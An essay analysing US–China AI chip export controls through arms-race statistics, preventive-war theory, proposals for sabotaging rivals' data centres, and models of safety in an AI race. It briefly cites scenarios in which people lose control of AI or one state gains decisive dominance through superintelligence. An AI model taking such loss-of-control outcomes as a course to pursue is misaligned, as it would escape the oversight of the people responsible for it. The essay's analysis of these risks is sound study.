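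Supporters and critics of the controls could both be right, but about different years. Withholding 850,000 H200s would reduce China's compute in 2026 unless it led Chinese companies to produce that much extra compute themselves. That is nearly Huawei's entire output for the year, and Huawei could not have made many more chips without more memory. Withholding the chips therefore almost certainly enlarged the American lead in 2026. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories have their own EUV machines and memory by then, because a factory built in response to the controls would keep producing long after the withheld chips would have worn out. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this later effect, and supporters who expect AI to transform the balance of power before 2030 do not think it matters much.

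### What they cost American companies

Economists have measured the effects on American suppliers more carefully. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls with similar companies that had no such customers. After a new control, the affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. They cut ties even with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

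*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), simulates a complete end to American chip sales in China. ITIF is a Washington research group that receives funding from technology companies. In the simulation, American chip companies lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. A policy meant to protect the American lead would then also reduce the research on which that lead depends.

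ITIF's scenario is much more severe than the controls so far, and it assumes that companies cannot sell the chips elsewhere, which has not been true of AI chips. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and called the controls a failure. Yet Nvidia's total revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year ending January 2023 to $130 billion two years later, because buyers in other countries wanted every chip it could make. Losing sales in China would be more serious for toolmakers such as ASML, which have fewer customers, or for Nvidia if the AI boom ended.

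## Whether seeking a lead makes conflict more likely

Disputes between two countries that have both been building up their militaries become wars more often than other disputes, but political scientists disagree about why. The statistics behind this finding cover military spending, not export controls or AI. The claim that seeking a lead in AI could result in the use of force therefore rests mostly on theory and a few historical cases.

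### Huntington's account of arms races

In *Arms Races* (1958), the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". He wrote that such a race reflects a disagreement over the proper balance of power between them. He also distinguished relative goals from absolute ones. Britain, for example, had a relative goal for its battleships but an absolute one for its cruisers, because it needed cruisers to patrol its empire whatever other navies did.

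Huntington argued that arms races would be impossible if every state had absolute goals. Even one rival with a steady absolute goal would prevent a full race, because the other would be reacting to a fixed number. But he thought few great powers could safely adopt such a goal, and that a government that announced one was probably either concealing a desire for superiority or trying to avoid the competition. Germany's army law of 1893 was supposed to create a force that no other power could surpass. Germany then neglected its army in favor of its navy, and in 1911 it suddenly realized that France and Russia were stronger on land.

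Huntington expected the weaker state to start most arms races by demanding parity or superiority. A stronger state could start one by demanding a higher ratio, but he thought the extra security from going from 2:1 to 3:1 was rarely worth the cost and the political tension. The SCALE Act's ceiling would require a much larger step, from roughly 7:1 to 20:1. But Huntington offered no measurements to support his judgement, and he was writing about weapons, which do not earn money as chips do.

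Huntington thought war was most likely early in an arms race. The first dangerous moment comes when one state has begun to build up its arms and the other must decide how to respond. Peace is still possible if the second state finds allies or builds more arms itself, but it may instead attack while it is still ahead. If it does nothing, a second dangerous moment comes when it realises how weak it has become and rushes to catch up. The state that started the race may then fight to keep its gains, as Huntington thought Germany did after Britain and France rearmed late in the 1930s. If the two states get past these moments, each comes to expect the other's regular increases, and the race usually ends peacefully.

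Huntington also distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the same weapon, from qualitative ones, in which they replace it with a better one. He argued that each new weapon in a qualitative race starts the competition again. A lead in numbers tends to last, but he thought a lead in quality is always lost because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union, for example, tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. He considered quantitative races more dangerous because they take a growing share of a country's money and people, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice.

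By this reasoning, the United States could maintain a given ratio of its chips to China's for a long time, but would repeatedly lose a lead of some months in models. However, Huntington's theory doesn't account for one state denying technology to another, because he assumed that each state arms from its own resources. By withholding lithography machines, the United States is trying to stop Chinese engineers from making the same advances at the same time.

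Huntington's essay lists thirteen races. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted it in 1987, the editors added their judgement of how each race had ended. Huntington had not made that judgement for all thirteen.

| Race on Huntington's list | Years | Outcome added by the 1987 editors |
|---|---|---|
| France and England, naval | 1840–1866 | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1874–1894 | Petered out |
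| England against France and Russia, naval | 1884–1904 | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile, naval | 1890–1902 | Arms control |
| England and Germany, naval | 1898–1912 | Petered out |
| France and Germany, land | 1911–1914 | First World War |
| England and the United States, naval | 1916–1930 | Arms control |
| Japan and the United States, naval | 1916–1922 | Arms control |
| France and Germany, land | 1934–1939 | Second World War |
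| Soviet Union and Germany, land | 1934–1941 | Second World War |
| Germany and England, air | 1934–1939 | Second World War |
| United States and Japan, naval | 1934–1941 | Second World War |
| Soviet Union and United States, nuclear | From 1946 | Still under way |

The editors calculated that the races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, those that ended in arms control about 10, and those that petered out about 20. (They wrote that five races petered out, but their table shows four.) They took this as some support for Huntington's view that long races are safer. The support is weak because a race takes a long time to peter out, whereas war can interrupt it in any year, so the races that end in war would be shorter even if the risk of war stayed constant. Also, four of the five races that ended in war ended in the same war.

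### What the statistics show

Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), tested the link between arms races and war on 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each country's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the result would be high only if both had been arming quickly. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and in three of the other 71.

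Paul Diehl's 1983 article, also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed Wallace's coding and measure and found almost no relationship between mutual build-ups and war. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars had no build-up before them. *Simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a blog post for students, summarises the case against Wallace: he never published his measure, it could count one-sided build-ups as arms races, and most of his evidence came from splitting the world wars into many separate disputes.

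In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by combining different measures of arming with different sets of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and significant in every combination, and excluding the contested cases from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had counted as peaceful were between countries that went to war within five years.

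| Test | Disputes covered | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 between major powers | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 between major powers, 1816–1970 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 257 involving major powers | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *Simple tests for arms races war* | 2,324 between strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

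The blog post seems to have swapped two of Diehl's counts, so the table uses the ones that fit his published percentages. He had only 12 disputes after build-ups, so the difference he found could easily be chance. The last row is a new test by the blog's author, who warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished. The three later tests otherwise have quite similar results. In them, disputes became wars roughly two to three times as often after a mutual build-up as without one, but about three quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up did not become wars.

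All these tests start with disputes, so they can't detect an arms race that prevented a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), avoided this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and then looking at what followed. Disputes and wars both became more common, although disputes should have become rarer if arming deterred rivals.

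In *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002), Sample found that build-ups made escalation more likely in disputes between two major states and between two minor states, but not in disputes between a major and a minor one. Among major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War, which is a less alarming result and the one that matters most for the United States and China. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, or there may have been too few wars between major states for a pattern to show.

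### Arming and fighting can have the same cause

Countries with a serious quarrel are likely both to arm and to fight, so arming and war could occur together even if arming did not cause war. Governments also arm because they expect a war, in which case the danger of war causes the arms race.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of arms races from that of existing hostility. Sample, in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998), took account of the issue in dispute, the countries' history of disputes, their defence burdens and the balance of power, and still found a strong link between military buildups and war. Gibler and his colleagues used a statistical model meant to isolate the effect of arms races, with the same result. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl gave more weight to the rivalry itself, and found that arms races were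 linked to war mainly between long-standing rivals. This could mean that arms races make bad relationships more dangerous, or that the worst relationships produce both arms races and war.

Crescenzi and Diehl, in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the connection between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. More recently, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou described the field as close to a stalemate, because researchers cannot infer motives from spending figures. Two countries may increase their budgets at the same time by coincidence, or because each fears a third country.

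The figures may not show how close a build-up came to causing a war. In the researchers' own example, the Ottoman Empire ordered two dreadnoughts after losing to the Greek navy in the First Balkan War. Greece ordered ships too, but they would arrive later, so the Greek prime minister and a senior general began to seriously consider attacking first. Then the First World War broke out and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. A data set would record a build-up without a war, although the researchers think only luck prevented one.

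None of these studies measures whether a government had a relative-lead target, or whether it held its rival back by denying it supplies. They are evidence that rivals who arm against each other face a higher risk of war, and perhaps that the arming adds to that risk. They cannot show whether a ten-to-one lead in civilian chips would also make war more likely.

A lead could provoke a rival to use force. The rival may mistake defensive measures for preparations to attack. It may also attack because it expects to be weaker later, or because another country has cut it off from something it needs.

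### When defence looks like attack

Many scholars, including Jervis, expect the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures alarm others, to be worst when attacking is easier than defending. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), Trager describes the usual reasoning that aggressive states attack more often because they are more likely to win, and that states content with what they have may attack out of fear.

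The historical evidence that war is less likely when defenders have the advantage is "decidedly mixed", according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013). The supporting evidence includes the peace among major powers since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which favour the defender. Distance also favours the defender, and neighbours have fought far more often than distant states.

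Leaders' biases can make matters worse. George Downs's encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* describes psychological research from the 1970s and 1980s which held that leaders underestimate how much of a rival's arming is defensive or a product of domestic politics, and assume that the rival knows their own arming is defensive. Miscounting a rival's forces has a similar effect. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than theirs, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more. Given those figures, both governments would have expanded their armies even if they wanted only parity.

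But Downs also reports that later researchers saw several famous races, including the one between Britain and Germany, as calculated contests between a weaker state that wanted to rise and a stronger one that wanted to stay ahead. If they were right, the two sides understood each other well enough, and reassurance would not have ended the competition.

Chips are a likely source of misunderstanding because they have both civilian and military uses. So far, though, American controls and Chinese countermeasures have involved only the milder forms of escalation. China's protests about "containment" show that it regards the controls as hostile, but they don't show that it has misread them. A relative-lead target could make reassurance harder, because a government that openly seeks to keep its rival at a tenth of its own strength cannot easily tell that rival it has nothing to fear.

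### Fighting before the balance shifts

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two rational governments should prefer a deal that reflects who would probably have won. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other's strength or determination, which both have reason to exaggerate. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is known as a commitment problem. Powell (2006) argued that the same kind of commitment problem underlies both preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects to grow weaker, and pre-emptive attacks, which it launches because it expects the enemy to strike soon.

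A hypothetical example shows how preventive war can be rational. Two states, A and B, share something worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 50 whatever the outcome. Fighting now is therefore worth 450 to each on average, while an even split is worth 500, so both should prefer the split.

Suppose, however, that B expects its chance of winning to fall to 10 percent next year. A war over the remaining nine years would then be worth only 40 to B, so A would not have to offer it more than that. Even if A gave B the full 100 this year, B could count on only 140 in total, which is less than the 450 it can expect from fighting now. A would be willing to promise B half for all ten years, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

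If B expected its chance to fall only to 45 percent, it could get up to 455 by waiting and would have no reason to fight. So the danger depends more on how far and how fast the balance is about to move than on the size of the lead. If the odds depend on the ratio of the two stocks, a rival's prospects worsen from year to year when the leader is climbing from 7:1 to 20:1 or wants an "ever-widening gap", but not when the leader holds steady at 10:1.

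The risk of war also depends on how much damage it would do. If war did more than 400 in damage to each side, fighting now would be worth less than 100 to B, and A could keep the peace with this year's payment alone. A nuclear war would do far more damage than either side could make up for by winning. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the United States or China to start a major war over AI, as long as both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. It gives more reason to worry about less destructive actions, such as a cyberattack on a data centre.

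In *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War*, Joseph Maiolo argues that Hitler became reckless enough to attack Poland because he knew by the spring of 1939 that he was losing the arms race. In Maiolo's account, Hitler had expected to build a decisive military lead while other powers stood by. By the end of 1937, however, a lack of steel and other materials had stopped German rearmament from growing, just as Germany's rivals were speeding up theirs. The prospect of a general war deterred Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia in September 1938, and within weeks of the Munich agreement all the main powers were arming faster.

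Hitler had wanted a war of conquest from the start, and the arms race mainly affected when the war began and against whom. Maiolo does not claim that the race forced anyone to fight. This case is good evidence that falling behind can hasten a war that a leader already wants, but much weaker evidence that it would make a cautious government start one.

Governments have often considered preventive war and decided against it. Huntington mentions three cases: Germany in 1875, when France was rebuilding its army; Poland and France, where some people argued for it when the Nazis began to rearm; and the United States, where a small group argued for it before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. The British government also never adopted Fisher's idea of destroying the German fleet. The clearest cases of states choosing preventive war are Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, after Egypt had begun to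 buy Soviet arms, and Japan's attack on the United States. Nobody has shown how often states choose war when a rival is arming, since historians notice the wars more readily than the occasions when nothing happened.

### Japan in 1941 and the fear of being cut off

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If a country depends on foreign supplies and its leaders expect to lose them, they foresee decline and may fight before it sets in. This is a version of the preventive-war argument in which trade restrictions cause the decline, and it is the version most directly relevant to denial.

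Japan in 1941 is an example. When the American oil embargo began that summer, Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less in a major war. Each month it waited, it used up fuel that its navy would need to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

There are several objections to blaming the embargo. The United States imposed it because Japan was already expanding. Japan could probably have recovered its trade by withdrawing from Indochina and China, but it chose war over giving up its conquests. A government with different aims could have chosen otherwise. Maiolo adds that Japanese officers had conquered Manchuria ten years before the embargo to gain raw materials for a future total war. Copeland answers that Japan had feared exclusion from foreign markets since the Depression, when other countries raised tariffs.

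Japan had a separate reason to hurry because the naval balance was about to turn sharply against it. Huntington regards the attack as partly an attempt to forestall the effects of America's new two-ocean fleet. Japanese planners faced a shrinking oil reserve and a growing enemy fleet at the same time, and both pushed them to act soon, so the case cannot show whether denial or outbuilding was decisive.

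Other embargoes have not led to war. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and the Soviet Union never attacked them over it. This is consistent with Copeland's theory, because the Soviet economy depended little on Western trade. On that theory, though, an embargo is dangerous only if the target needs the goods badly, cannot replace them, and thinks it might be able to take them by force.

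China meets these conditions only in part. Its economy and armed forces can function without the best foreign chips, and it can make weaker ones at home. The chips it already has will also work for years, unlike an oil reserve, which runs down with use. Beijing's effort to rely on its own suppliers should reduce its fear of being cut off. On Copeland's reasoning, China's self-sufficiency would therefore make war less likely, even though it would narrow Washington's lead.

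Taiwan complicates this because TSMC's factories are there. If American controls keep China from buying TSMC's best chips, China has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories, and the United States has more to lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) suggests that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies using TSMC's chips were close to AI as capable as people. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders would do. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry, and invading to capture the factories would probably fail because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers.

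### Sabotage as a cheaper form of prevention

The best-known argument that a race for AI dominance would provoke sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could let one state dominate all the others. They argue that a rival that saw this coming would try to prevent it, starting with spying and covert sabotage of the leader's training runs, and might go on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

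"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI rivals could keep the peace if each knows that the other can disable its most ambitious projects, because neither would then gain by bidding for dominance. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It advises governments to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

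This is the preventive-war argument applied to an action with much milder consequences for the state that takes it. In the invented example, B would gladly accept the consequences of sabotage to stop its chance of winning from falling to 10 percent, even if it would never start a nuclear war. The argument also depends on what kind of lead the stronger state seeks. An open-ended lead, unlike a modest ratio that leaves the weaker side able to defend itself, looks very much like the bid for dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to resist.

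Critics doubt that such threats would work as nuclear deterrence does. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot reliably tell how close a rival is. They can watch data centres and chip purchases but may miss a better algorithm, so they could attack needlessly or too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states do not need perfect information to deter each other.

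Sabotage would also do little to change the ratio of one country's computing power to another's. SpaceX's Colossus 2 holds about 1.1 million of America's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. If China destroyed all of it, an American lead of seven to one would fall only to about six and a half to one. An attacker could delay one company's largest training run for some months, but would have to hit many sites to change the national ratio much, and each further attack would make retaliation more likely.

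Past attacks on nuclear programmes show that states will sabotage a feared technology in a weaker country. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Neither attack led directly to a major war. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's nuclear plants, even when one was about to lose its advantage. These precedents therefore do not show that China would sabotage AI development in the United States.

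Formal and informal models of an AI race usually find a danger of conflict. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues consider a race in which AI can speed up its own development and no agreement limits that development. In their model, one superpower comes to dominate, a trailing one attacks before it loses, or people lose control of the AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a government that believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should expect its rivals to believe this too and act on it. In the 2026 model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, each country has a standing motive for sabotage. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's theory and claims that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state has superintelligence.

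These works explain how a conflict might start, but they are not evidence that one is likely, because their conclusions follow from their assumptions about AI. A rival has a strong motive to act early if the leader's advantage is huge, sudden and permanent, but waiting is the better choice if new AI spreads to other countries within a year, as it has so far. The Cairo Review points out that a government might attack because it believes its rival is about to win, even if both are years from winning.

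### Whether a clear lead is safer than a narrow one

Supporters of a large lead argue that it makes conflict less likely, because a rival with no chance of winning will not fight, while one that has almost caught up may be tempted to. On this view, letting the lead shrink is the dangerous policy, and the United States would be safer with a lead of twenty to one than with a lead of two to one.

Some of the evidence supports this. Huntington thought that war became more likely just before military superiority passed from one side to the other. Sample found that build-ups do not raise the risk of war between major and minor states, which is also what one would expect if a very unequal balance deterred the weaker side. But China would still be a major power with a twentieth of America's chips, because it would keep its nuclear weapons, army and factories.

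Huntington also wrote that some of the most stable balances have been unequal ones. His example is the French navy, which stayed at about two thirds of the British from the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s. Even if the ratio was stable, Britain and France fought several major wars in that period, including those against Napoleon. They remained at peace between 1865 and 1884, when the ratio was similar.

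A lead in weapons has not always deterred an attack. In May 1940, according to Maiolo, the Allies had 4,204 tanks to Germany's 2,439 and about 14,000 artillery pieces to its 7,378. Hitler and his generals expected the Allied advantage to grow and thought they would have only one chance, so Germany attacked anyway, and it won in six weeks. A country that counts on its lead to deter a rival has to consider what the rival expects from waiting.

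The early nuclear age is a better comparison, since the United States had a clear lead in a new technology. From 1945 to 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs. The *Arms Race* encyclopedia entry says that this did not make Stalin more conciliatory, and that he continued his own programme. By 1961 the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. The next year the Soviet Union secretly put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to narrow the gap, and this brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The American lead may have helped persuade the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to back down, but it was also one of his reasons for sending the missiles.

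Another school holds that peace is safest when each side has enough weapons to retaliate. Intriligator and Brito argued that some arms races therefore lead to peace, and that some disarmament could lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that this result depends on questionable assumptions about when a state would launch a nuclear attack. Even if the result holds, it supports both sides having adequate forces rather than one side having a twenty-to-one lead.

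Downs reports that game theorists advise a state to show that it will build enough to cancel any advantage its rival tries to gain, but no more. This should teach the rival that racing is pointless without making it fear defeat. A fixed and moderate ratio target could serve this purpose, since the leader would build only when its rival did. An open-ended lead could not, because the leader would keep building even if its rival stopped.

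## What a lead is for, and whether it can be spent on safety

Supporters of an American lead in AI want it for military advantage, for influence over the world's rules and markets, and for time to make powerful systems safe before China builds them. These aims require different kinds of lead. Taking time for safety also lets China catch up, which a government cannot allow if its policy is to keep the whole lead.

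### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028 and the lead is still growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts AI to use faster than the United States does.

Anthropic thinks the close contest would be dangerous. It expects armed forces to deploy new AI capabilities within weeks. In April 2026 it gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws. Anthropic also fears that AI will free authoritarian governments from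 depending on human police and censors.

The paper argues that companies in a neck-and-neck race would release models sooner and test them less, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese laboratories for customers, and it wants Washington to restrict their access to chips, stop them from training on American models' answers, and promote American AI abroad. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), count export controls as part of an implicit subsidy that has raised the value of American firms by constraining their strongest competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that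 AI companies pushed the idea of a race because it serves them. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims but not to reject them, and Nvidia has an equally strong commercial reason to argue the opposite.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 chip controls in the Biden White House, wants an open-ended lead. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he said that being further ahead is always better and that the United States should slow China down wherever it can. He also expects being six months behind to become a greater disadvantage as AI improves faster. But even if every extra month of lead has some value, it may not outweigh the resulting lost sales, strained alliances and Chinese retaliation. McGuire said he would dispute most claims that slowing China hurts America, but he did not go through them.

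Sullivan took those drawbacks seriously even while his official aim was "as large of a lead as possible". In *Jake Sullivan*, a ChinaTalk interview, he said that cutting China off altogether would have provoked a drastic reaction. He also wanted to separate security concerns from ordinary commerce, and he needed the support of allies and American companies. By 2026 he was sceptical of relative goals in general. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the United States would have failed if it pulled ahead on "some relative metric" without making its people safer or better off. He still opposed relaxing the chip controls.

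### How large a lead each purpose needs

A better AI model gives a military advantage only once the armed forces have adopted it. McGuire argued that with a lead of 18 to 24 months, America would stay ahead even if China adopted AI faster. His host, Sebastian Mallaby, answered that the real lead was three to six months, and that the speed of adoption may matter more than a gap of that size. The two claims are compatible, and together they suggest that today's lead is too short to guarantee a military advantage.

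The necessary lead is easier to specify for defence against cyberattacks. If companies and public agencies need nine months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, a nine-month lead is long enough for that model, and a tenth month adds little. The next model will find new flaws, so defenders will need a lead again, but not a longer one unless repairs get slower. This purpose therefore supports a numerical lag target. Compute helps defenders because searching millions of programs for flaws takes a great deal of inference.

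Influence over markets depends less on having the best model. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. They were popular because they were cheap and anyone could download them. Having more compute helps more here than being months ahead, since companies with more chips can serve more customers. Anthropic argues that denying China American chips also helps, because China can export its own older chips only if it has enough American ones to use at home.

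International bodies write most technical standards, and a government that does not take part in them will have little influence over those rules, however large its lead in chips. Sullivan complains that the United States is stepping away from these bodies.

Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months is for the lag between models, but its main proposal is to restrict compute. The United States has about five times China's compute if the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad count as Chinese. If compute doubles every nine months, that is a lead of about 21 months. Most estimates put American models no more than nine months ahead, so this rough calculation suggests that less than half of the compute lead has carried over to models.

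Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Increasing America's advantage from five times to 11 times equals about ten more months of compute growth. If less than half of that again showed up in models, the lead of American models would grow by about four months, to 13 at most, barely within Anthropic's range.

Anthropic expects a larger effect. It also wants to stop distillation, which it blames for much of China's progress, and it thinks a compute advantage compounds because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use AI to build the next AI. But the Asia Society says the gap between the two countries' models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. Anthropic answers that smuggling, rented chips and distillation kept Chinese laboratories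 close, so the controls have never had a fair test.

### More than one contest

Colin Kahl, who led Pentagon policy under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are in several separate competitions rather than one race. They are competing over the best models, computing infrastructure, the spread of technology and standards abroad, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. An edge in one does not automatically bring an edge in the others. He accepts that America has the best models and far more compute, but says the difference between models is already marginal for everyday work such as summarising documents or answering customers. He expects an "asymmetric" balance in which each country leads in some areas. Kahl and Jim Mitre had earlier counted five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

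Anthropic partly agrees with Kahl. It also says "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and it divides the competition into model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. But it thinks the most intelligent models will largely determine military power and market share, whereas Kahl thinks each contest can have a different outcome. The popularity of cheap Chinese models supports Kahl's view of markets, while Mythos supports Anthropic's view in cybersecurity, where a better model was useful almost at once.

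If Kahl is right, China could lead in robotics or in sales to developing countries despite a ten-to-one disadvantage in compute. A government that judged its overall position by the compute ratio could therefore believe it was ahead while it was behind in areas it cared about more.

Other critics think that spreading AI through the economy will matter more than having the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this case in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic published in ChinAI. He has studied more than ten technologies used throughout the economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of one or two years in models will make little difference, and the long-term drawbacks of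 chip controls, such as the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry, will matter more.

Ding's research also casts doubt on Anthropic's fear that China would adopt AI faster. He notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He concedes that self-improving AI might spread faster than electricity did. But he points to an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output.

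The Firefox case suggests that the value of a short lead depends on how the model is used. Firefox's developers needed a month to benefit from a new model, because fixing software flaws requires no new factories and little reorganisation. Rebuilding an army's logistics would take longer because it requires both. A short lead could therefore matter a great deal in cybersecurity and hardly at all in manufacturing.

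### How a lead could make caution affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the claim that a leader can be careful and still win. Several teams are racing to build a very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

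A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as

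*s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1, without losing the race. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.3 cuts that chance to 40 percent, and a lead of 0.5 cuts it to zero.

In this model, a lead larger than *e* adds no further safety, so safety is a reason to seek a sufficient lead, not the largest possible one. How a country gets its lead also matters. If a government extends its lead from 0.3 to 0.4 by denying its rival chips, and this raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety it can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Nobody can measure enmity on such a scale, but denying a rival chips clearly creates more of it than outbuilding the rival does.

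Ding cites Armstrong and colleagues when he questions whether a large American lead would be safer. The passage he quotes is about the number of teams, in a version of the model where each team knows only its own capability, so it does not support his doubt about the size of the lead. Later models support that doubt better.

### When the gap is known, and when the laggard gambles

A relative-lead target requires a government to find out how far ahead it is, and that knowledge can be dangerous. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both capabilities. In the model, teams that discover they are close in capability cut their precautions to get ahead.

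Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is:

P(*i* wins) = exp(*mk*ᵢ) / [exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)]

Here *k* is a state's score and *m* is decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 above its rival's wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

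Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that revealing capabilities can reduce risk. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close drastically cut safety. The first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races. The AI race is highly decisive if AI soon builds its own successors and the first state to reach that point wins everything. In that case, publishing a narrow lead would increase the risk. If luck and later catching up still matter a lot, publishing it would probably reduce the risk.

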